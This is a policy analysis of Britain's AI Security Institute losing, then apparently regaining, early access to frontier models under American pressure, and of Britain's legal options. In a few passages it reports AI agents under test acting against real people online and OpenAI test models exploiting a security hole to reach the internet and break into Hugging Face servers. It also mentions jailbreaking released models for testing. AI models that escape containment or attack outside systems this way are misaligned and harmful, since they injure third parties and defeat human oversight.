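AISI began its Zero Energy runs on GPT-6.2 Astra seven days before the launch and finished them four days before it. SecureBio, a private American non-profit that studies biological risks, received access much earlier, on 26 October, 22 days before the launch, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November, and delivered its final report on 13 November, the day AISI's runs ended.

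SecureBio's testing shows how the extra time can help. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to stop dangerous biological orders. SecureBio told OpenAI more than two weeks before the launch, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw would have mattered mainly if somebody got past the filters.

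OpenAI had only four days between the end of AISI's runs and the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra. The company told The Guardian that the model launched with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who want broader access. AISI's findings may have prompted these changes, but Thesis9, which relays the account, reports only that they came after the tests. AISI's early access has led to repairs before. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the government's annual report credits the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through testing before deployment.

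AISI's later start is consistent with a rule that American government testers go first, but it does not show that such a rule still exists. The Zero Energy runs began on 10 November, and AISI could have had the model for other work before then. It may also have preferred to wait for a nearly finished version.

### The American partner since October

AISI's counterpart in Washington is CAISSI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, cites unnamed sources who said officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story said this raised concerns about the centre's independence.

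The word "informally" suggests that CAISSI still officially answers to the Commerce Department. The concern is still understandable, because the White House negotiates with developers about their launches and has signed an accord with six of them. An office with a stake in those negotiations could press testers to rush or prolong a review, or to soften an awkward finding. The reported request is not evidence that anyone has done so.

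Britain risks delays if American testers still go first, because whoever directs them can also decide how long AISI waits. Under the reported arrangement, a White House office could influence both the US-first rule and the speed of the American tests.

British officials cannot easily complain about political control, since their own government moved AISI into the Cabinet Office in July. But AISI's position matters less to the developers, because Britain has no export controls that could stop an American launch.

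There is little sign that the two governments have resumed testing American models together. Their latest known joint assessment, in July, was of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The American help with Zero Energy came from SpecterOps, a private company. Joint tests like those of 2024 would remove much of the argument about which government tests first, because both would test the model at the same time.

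### Did the reversal make the difference?

OpenAI's record shows no change in AISI's access after the reversal. AISI had access to the company's flagship model before launch in September, when the White House may already have made its request, and again in November, after the White House had dropped it. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI launched two days before Politico revealed the request, would be a better test. It is not known whether AISI had access to either model before launch. If it had access to neither, the request probably affected OpenAI.

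Anthropic's record fits the reversal. AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, but it probably got Mythos 5.2 before its launch in November. However, these are only two models from one company, and other things besides the White House's position changed between the two releases.

AISI's own pause is the most obvious rival explanation, because it ended about ten days before The Telegraph's story. Developers had less reason to give AISI a dangerous model while it could not run its most dangerous tests. However, the pause applied only to the highest-risk cyber work, and AISI examined GPT-6 Astra's alignment and monitorability midway through it. AISI could presumably have done the same for Mythos 5.1, so the pause may explain missing cyber results, but not why Anthropic left AISI out altogether.

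Anthropic might also have widened access without a US reversal, because its work with the US government to add partners abroad could have expanded to include government testers.

The Americans may have finished their reviews earlier, and this is the explanation that matters most for the next model. If they completed their review of Mythos 5.2 before its launch, Anthropic could then have given it to AISI without breaking a US-first rule. The same is true of GPT-6.2 Astra. Britain would then have early access only while American reviews stay short. On 17 November, five weeks after the reported reversal, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still wrote that AISI's way of working "has been under threat".

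Either developer could clear this up by publishing the dates when each government received the model and finished testing it. SecureBio has already published these dates for its own work on GPT-6.2 Astra. If AISI began testing while the American review was still running, the White House had really given up its priority over the UK.

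## What are the arguments for and against testing in the United States first?

Testing in the United States first makes Britain wait, so defenders of the policy have to show that Americans gain something from the delay. The unnamed official who defended the September request said that the government wanted to secure American systems first and that the developers are American companies. A defender could add that every extra tester might lose control of a dangerous model. No official is known to have said this about AISI, but it fits the June executive order, which made it policy to protect American technology from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". Few people have debated the request in public, so any unattributed argument below is our own.

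### Securing American systems

A model that is good at hacking can find previously unknown software flaws. If Americans test the model first, the US government can start repairing its own systems before others learn about the flaws. The June order gave the military 30 days to make the cyber defence of its systems a priority. It also told the homeland security department to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most powerful models where appropriate.

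But AISI is unlikely to attack anyone. If a British tester learns that a model can break into hospital networks, American hospitals are in no more danger unless the model or the findings leak. British hospitals may run the same software, and a delay gives them less time to prepare.

A defender could reply that a government owes its first duty to its own citizens and need not reveal its weaknesses to anyone, even an ally, until it has fixed them. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the results of American security scans secret, but it doesn't justify keeping the model from AISI, because a test on a simulated network in London shows what the model can do without revealing where a particular American network is weak.

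Secrecy also helps only for a limited time, because attackers may be able to download a model with similar abilities within five to seven months, according to an estimate that the news service MLex attributes to Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official. The White House left open-weight models out of its voluntary testing. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, whose office reportedly made the September request, wants American open-source AI to become a top choice around the world. Today's open models are weaker than the ones his office wanted to hold back, and a few months is still useful time for repairs, but Britain needs that time as much as the United States does.

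### The danger of another tester

Suppose that each organisation with access to a model has a 1% chance of losing control of it before launch, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n organisations loses control is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Adding a second organisation raises this chance from 1% to 1.99%, while adding a 21st raises it from 18.2% to 19.0%.

These figures are invented, but they show that one more tester adds about a percentage point in either case, while 20 early customers add far more. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners in June, and Anthropic reportedly gave Mythos 5.1 to American organisations comparable to AISI in September. A government worried mainly about the number of organisations with access would shorten the list of partners first. The government could argue that AISI is riskier than most partners because it tests with safeguards off, but that is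 a reason to set conditions on how AISI works.

Developers are also better targets for thieves than AISI is. Someone who broke into AISI could misuse its account, but could not copy a model that stays on the developer's computers. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian that the developers' own security could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models, as Butcher reports. Access through AISI can still add risk, but with security that weak at the developers, shutting AISI out would leave most of the danger in place.

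The July incident, in which AI agents in AISI's tests acted against real people online, makes the risk of accidents harder to dismiss. But American developers have had similar accidents. Stuff's *Experimental AI systems have been going on hacking sprees* (2026) describes how OpenAI models being tested used a previously unknown security hole to reach the internet. The models then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

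Two testers will probably have more accidents than one, but testing in the United States first reduces the number of testers only if the American review lasts until launch. Otherwise, AISI still runs its tests, a few weeks later and perhaps in more of a hurry. The delay could make those tests safer if the Americans passed on what they had learned, for example that a model tends to attack outsiders.

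### American companies, American rules

Washington has a say in who tests the companies' models partly because the companies are American. But it could just as well use that authority to encourage them to share models with allies early, so their nationality doesn't determine what Washington should decide.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with the administration's insistence that developers take part voluntarily, because developers who are free to decline do not have to follow the policy. A government can ask for things it cannot compel, and the June export controls showed that this one could compel a good deal. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats that power as the problem, because a government can later require what it first presents as voluntary.

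RUSI accepts that governments may have good reason to see models before release, and that developers may reasonably give vetted experts more access than other people. Its main complaint about the June order is that officials decide which models it covers "on criteria that no one outside can see". It contrasts this with the European Union's AI Office, which can require access to models under powers set out in a published law.

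Nationality is a poor basis for deciding which government should test a model first. Britain could claim priority over models that Google DeepMind develops in London, and every government has an interest in products sold to its own citizens, but they can't all go first.

Some of Trump's allies have doubts about restricting American models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned in June that limiting access to the best models could undercut the president's plan to win the AI race. Sacks was writing about limits on releases, which reduce companies' sales, whereas a delay at one testing institute costs them almost nothing directly. Such a delay could still add to the worry RUSI describes, that countries unsure of their access to American models will turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese.

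### What Britain's tests add

The most concrete argument for early British access is that AISI has used it to find vulnerabilities. In *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, the American think tank CEPA reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI identified more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before launch. In spring 2026, AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to a New York Times article in The Star.

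The US centre has more experience than its small testing budget suggests. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, the Miami Herald reported. It also leads a taskforce on national security testing with members from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST, the standards agency it belongs to. Some of those agencies may have staff and secret information that AISI lacks.

US agencies were slower to organise the work. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported in mid-August that officials were still deciding which agencies would do what, although the White House had already finished its framework. None of this shows that AISI is better at testing models than the whole American government, but AISI finds enough that testing is worse without it.

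A second tester can catch flaws that the first one misses, even if the second is weaker overall. Suppose American testers and AISI would each miss 30% of serious flaws. If their misses are unrelated, only 9% of the flaws will get past both (0.3 × 0.3). If they use similar methods, AISI might miss 60% of the flaws that the Americans missed, so 18% would get past both, which is still much better than 30%. Some overlap is likely, because evaluators in the United States already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note.

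A second American tester could provide the same check, and non-profits such as SecureBio already do some of this work. But Washington has more ways to pressure an American organisation. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that the American centre would probably keep evaluating models but might no longer be able to publish its findings. A White House spokeswoman responded that many agencies contribute to the president's AI programme. The centre did publish a joint assessment with AISI in July, though of a Chinese model. The later report that the centre's officials were answering informally to a White House office adds to concern about its independence.

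Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI can act as an "honest broker" because it belongs to neither of the AI superpowers. AISI is harder to pressure than an American agency because Washington cannot give it orders, but the September request showed that Washington can threaten its access to models. AISI also depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests.

### Shared risks and shared findings

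When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, the Cabinet Office told ITPro that AI risks "do not stop at national borders". A model launched in California can be on sale in Britain the same day, and a criminal anywhere can use it against British targets, so the British government has its own reason to want flaws fixed before launch.

The Americans could meet part of that need by testing alone and passing on the results. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, told CEPA that the institute's partnership with the US government was "very robust" because Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing network. But CEPA says governments do not want to depend on classified American assessments. Britain would have to trust findings it could not check, and the Americans might not have looked for the dangers that worry Britain most.

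Letting every worried government test unreleased models would also cause problems. CEPA warns that companies could face overlapping tests with conflicting standards. That is a fair argument against giving a dozen institutes the right to delay a launch, but AISI has no such right, and a developer could give it access without doing the same for every other institute.

If Washington keeps Britain out, Britain could also stop sharing what it finds. Under their 2024 agreement, the two institutes were to share research as well as access to models. AISI has other partners. It says it agreed in May 2026 to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and that a joint British-German statement on AI safety followed in June. In April, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to a Reuters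 story in ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

All three steps came before the September request, so they were not retaliation, and no British official is known to have threatened any. Retaliation would also hurt Britain, because AISI has to tell American developers about flaws to get them fixed, and Britain relies on American intelligence in many other areas. Cooperation is more likely to decline gradually than to end suddenly, as British staff put more of their time into partnerships where access is secure.

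### Thirty days, in turn or together

How much testing time Britain loses under a US-first rule depends on how long the American tests take. Suppose a developer has a model ready for testers 30 days before its public launch and will not move the launch date. Under the June order, a developer could allow more than 30 days, but this example assumes it doesn't.

Suppose also that the developer needs seven days to repair a flaw, which is how long OpenAI took to supply updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's preliminary findings. Testers would then have to report a flaw by day 23 for the repair to be ready at launch.

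| Arrangement | Days AISI has the model | Days AISI can test and still get a flaw repaired before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Americans test alone for 30 days | 0 | 0 |
| Americans test alone for 20 days, then AISI | 10 | 3 |
| Americans start 5 days early, then both test | 25 | 18 |
| Both test from the first day | 30 | 23 |

A 20-day American review takes up two-thirds of the 30-day window but cuts AISI's useful time by almost nine-tenths, from 23 days to three. In three days, AISI could not have finished even its runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest cyber range, which took four. In the table's last two rows, the Americans can keep testing for the full 30 days and give up only their exclusive access.

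The length of the testing window before launch matters much more when governments take turns. The May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If the American review took 20 days, AISI would have 70 days left in a 90-day window, but with a 14-day window the model would launch before the Americans had finished. If each government wanted 30 days alone with the model, the developer would have to wait 60 days, which would give it a commercial reason to leave the second government out.

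Testing side by side has drawbacks too. The developer has to support two teams at once, and both may report the same flaw. Both may also spend time on an early version that the developer then changes, whereas a later tester sees a version closer to the finished product. These problems are manageable, since the two institutes tested models together in 2024. In October 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI described working with AISI and its American counterpart to strengthen their safeguards, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

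### What a short head start would achieve

Five days would probably be enough for the Americans to learn roughly what a model can do, since SecureBio had preliminary findings after four days. They could warn their own agencies before anyone abroad had the model, and warn AISI about any dangerous behaviour before AISI began testing. A head start would also accommodate the official's point about American companies, because the American government would still test first.

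Testing in the United States first would do little about theft or accidents, since AISI would still have the model for 25 days instead of 30. Only excluding AISI entirely would remove the risk it adds. Conditions on its access could reduce that risk with much less harm to Britain. The June order already subjects the American government's own access to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider threats, and developers could ask AISI to follow the same rules. Anthropic's August conditions for outside testers already address two causes of the July incident, open internet access and the lack of live monitoring.

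Full exclusion would also be necessary if the US government wanted to use access as leverage in negotiations, or to stop Britain learning about a model's abilities before launch. No official has stated either aim.

Finishing repairs to American systems is the only aim the official gave that could require excluding AISI until launch or later, because repairs can take months. Excluding AISI for this reason makes little sense when a model is about to go on general sale. If the repairs are unfinished at launch, criminals will be able to use the model while the systems are still vulnerable. To prevent that, the developer would have to postpone the launch for everyone, not just delay AISI's access. The argument works better for a restricted model such as Mythos 5.1, which the public cannot buy. Even then, its supporters would have to explain why a British government tester endangers unrepaired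 American systems more than the private organisations that already have the model.

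## What could Britain do if access were cut again?

If the White House again asked developers to keep new models from AISI, Britain could not order the companies to hand them over, because its agreements with them are voluntary. Parliament could create a legal power to do so, but British law applies to an American company through its presence in Britain, such as its customers, staff and offices. The law would therefore have little power over a model that stays on American servers and that nobody in Britain may use.

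### A duty to submit models before sale

The most direct remedy would be a law barring companies from selling a frontier model in Britain until AISI had a chance to test it. Labour came close to promising such a law in its 2024 election manifesto, which pledged "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's planned laws, repeated the aim but named no AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would turn the companies' voluntary testing commitments into legal duties. The government then delayed the bill and had still not introduced it by autumn 2026.

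In September 2026 Parliament's joint committee on human rights demanded a comprehensive AI bill with a new system of oversight, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, wrote on 8 October that the government was still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. By 30 November the government was planning new legislation, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), but no minister in Andy Burnham's government appears to have proposed a duty to submit models.

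Such a law would have to define which models it covered, set a time limit for the tests and give somebody the power to punish a company that refused. AISI would be an awkward choice of enforcer, because ministers founded it on the understanding that it would not regulate, and developers may be franker with a tester that cannot fine them. A separate regulator could enforce the law and leave the testing to AISI.

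The duty would work best for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI wanted to sell to the public. OpenAI would have had to submit it or give up its British customers. The duty would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, the one model AISI is known to have missed, because Anthropic was not offering it to anyone in Britain.

The effect of a British legal duty would also depend heavily on how Washington objected. It would help against an informal request like September's, because a developer could tell the White House that it had to obey the law in a country where it does business. But it would probably fail against an export-control order like June's, because a developer that gave AISI a model without a licence would risk criminal penalties at home, which would be worse than losing its British sales.

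A duty that begins when a model is sold would also not cover how companies use it before then. On 29 November AISI warned Burnham in a letter that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). A company could use a dangerous model in its own research for months without offering it to customers.

### What the European Union can demand

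The EU has legal powers that Britain lacks. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task) when a developer's documents are not enough to show whether the developer is following the law, or to investigate serious risks at EU level. The Commission can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the work. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

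Developers' duties under this part of the Act began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. No evaluation under Article 92 has become public in the four months since, though the Commission could be conducting one without announcing it.

The EU AI Act covers models that a developer puts on the EU market and exempts research and testing before that point. The Commission therefore can't normally insist on testing a model before its launch, and it probably had no more power than Britain to demand early access to Mythos 5.1. If Britain copied Article 92, AISI would gain a right to see more of a released model than an ordinary customer can. It would not regain the access in the weeks before launch that the September request threatened.

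### Narayan's speech and the cyber bill

On 12 October, the day after The Telegraph reported the reversal, Kanishka Narayan set out the government's plans in a speech at Imperial College London. He argued that institutions matter as much as laws, using the factory inspectorate of 1833 as his example. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, he said, but they had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so it created a body of inspectors, at first only four. AISI is in a weaker position than those inspectors, who had a legal right to enter mills, because it has no equivalent right of access to unreleased models.

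He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but announced no law on access. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament the same day, Narayan (2026) said that ministers had been working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. That is the closest either government has come to confirming the October reversal on the record, although by writing "retain" Narayan avoided admitting that AISI had lost any access. Narayan added that AISI was by then evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so AISI probably had at least one Gemini 4 model before its release.

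The legal changes he discussed were to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. The bill was already well advanced, having been introduced on 12 November 2025 according to the House of Commons' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). Butcher writes that the Telegraph had reported Narayan would announce amendments requiring critical infrastructure companies to report more AI-related security breaches.

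Narayan's announcement was more tentative. He said the government was "considering" how organisations could report near misses, how to reduce AI risks that spread from one organisation to another, and how to learn from AI incidents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says ministers would "explore" changes, including some to deal with AI systems that evade human oversight. These proposals concerned incidents and the safety of essential services, and none would have given AISI a right to see a model. In *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (2026), Woollacott questioned whether the pledges went far enough.

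The amendment that followed may go further. The government tabled it on 19 October to help understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Detailed rules would follow consultation with industry. But *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical article on the opinion site UnHerd, describes what appears to be the same amendment. Smith writes that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models and penalise them if they refused.

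Both descriptions could be accurate, since a government may take broad powers for a narrow stated purpose. Smith reads the clause as one that would reach foreign developers through their British customers. If an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model and its developer could both come under the bill as critical suppliers. That fits the bill's general approach. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* says the bill covers firms that provide relevant services in Britain, wherever they are established.

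An unreleased model has no British customers, so it could not bring its developer under the bill. But the developer might already be covered because a power company uses one of its older models. The wording of the clause and the later rules would determine whether the government could then demand tests of that developer's next model. Even if it could, making OpenAI test its own model is different from making OpenAI give the model to AISI.

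Smith also complained that ministers had added the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to examine it. A House of Lords committee had the opposite worry about the bill as a whole. On 16 November it said the bill fell short of the security standards the country needed and urged ministers to regulate more widely (Martin, 2026, *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was still proposed legislation four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

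### Bans and shutdown powers

Some members of Parliament want to ban the most dangerous AI. The Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present a UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, on 8 September. It would ban developing superintelligent AI in Britain and require ministers to track and limit systems that might lead to it, as Jones reported. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

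Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, a kind that rarely becomes law without the government's help. Even if it passed, it would apply only to work done in Britain. Its monitoring duty might give officials a reason to examine what Google DeepMind develops in London, but OpenAI and Anthropic could go on building their models in California. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that American politicians are considering a similar bill. Only that bill could directly bind those two companies in the United States.

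Peers also called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, a proposal that Kelly (2026) discussed in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. Britain could use such powers to cut off British users' access to a harmful service, whoever owned it. The powers would not help it identify harmful services beforehand. Kelly argues that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology.

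### Testing after release

AISI can test a model that is on general sale without a new law or Washington's agreement. But it would lose the chance to get flaws fixed before launch, and it would have to test the model with its safeguards on. AISI could get round some of these with jailbreaks, though a jailbroken model may not perform at its best, and the company might close AISI's account for repeatedly requesting cyberattacks.

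AISI could still test open-weight models if access were cut. It can download them, run them on its own computers and try to remove their safeguards, and no government can take back a copy it already has. These models lag the best closed ones by only months, so testing them could show AISI, after a delay, what the leading American models had been able to do.

A severe dispute could end even ordinary account access, as happened with Fable 5 in June. Models on restricted release would be unavailable from the start.

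Britain can also prepare for dangerous models that its experts have not seen. In two pilot programmes, officials used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities across 548 collections of government code in 18 departments, according to Narayan's written statement. Narayan announced an urgent extension of the work. The government is planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Narayan also said Britain would explore how its expertise in computer hardware could help with verification, meaning ways for outsiders to check a developer's claims about how it built or tested a model. If verification worked, British officials could rely more safely on American test results, but the developer would still have to let them check.

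### The G20 plan

Burnham hopes to make access part of a wider international deal. In September he told the United Nations that Britain would seek common safety standards through its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree on a core principle that humans always keep control of AI systems, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

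EconoTimes reports that the proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact, would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The safety checks are the most relevant to AISI, but independent checkers could be domestic or private. The companies that signed the White House accord in September also promised independent checks, and they plan to hire private auditors. To protect AISI's access, Britain would need the agreement to say that developers in one country will give testers from another access to their models.

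G20 agreements depend on consensus and have no legal force, so the United States could block that wording, or accept it and later ignore it. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report relaying Politico, lists obstacles including American reservations, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies, disagreements inside the British government and a tight timetable. A "coalition of the willing", the phrase in its headline, could set standards without Washington, but it would leave out the government whose consent matters most for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

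### What Britain has to bargain with

AISI's expertise is the asset that developers have the clearest reason to value, because AISI finds flaws they have missed. They may value it more if AISI also helps to write technical standards, since working with AISI early would help them learn what the standards would require. Narayan said AISI would take "a significant role" in shaping international understanding of technical standards, and that the government would publish its first views on them that afternoon.

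The institute's independence can also irritate the people it depends on. In its letter to Burnham, AISI said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits AISI with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments but describes its position as delicate as calls for regulation grow. If those calls succeed, companies may see dealing with the institute as a first step towards being fined.

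Google DeepMind's London headquarters gives Britain a different kind of leverage, since a court order could bind managers and staff who work there. The headquarters would also make American restrictions more disruptive. If the Commerce Department issued Google a directive like June's, which covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, it could bar many of DeepMind's London researchers from their own work. Smith gives the headquarters no weight, writing that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. DeepMind's American owner could move sensitive projects to California, though it would risk losing researchers who preferred to stay.

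Smith is also sceptical about Britain's market. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. She blames regulation, but Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so something else must explain at least part of its 7%. Even under the EU's stricter law, 89% of releases arrived on time, so most companies apparently accept regulation to reach a large market. The British market is much smaller, so a company that disliked a British testing law would lose less by leaving.

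The British government could put some pressure on developers without waiting for Parliament. It could refuse to buy from any that withheld models from AISI, and financial regulators could ask banks to be wary of models AISI had not tested. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has already called for more testing of models (Ingham, 2026, *AI minister Kanishka Narayan says major UK cyberattack is inevitable*). But the government is using frontier AI to repair its own software, so a boycott would deprive it of some of the best tools for that work.
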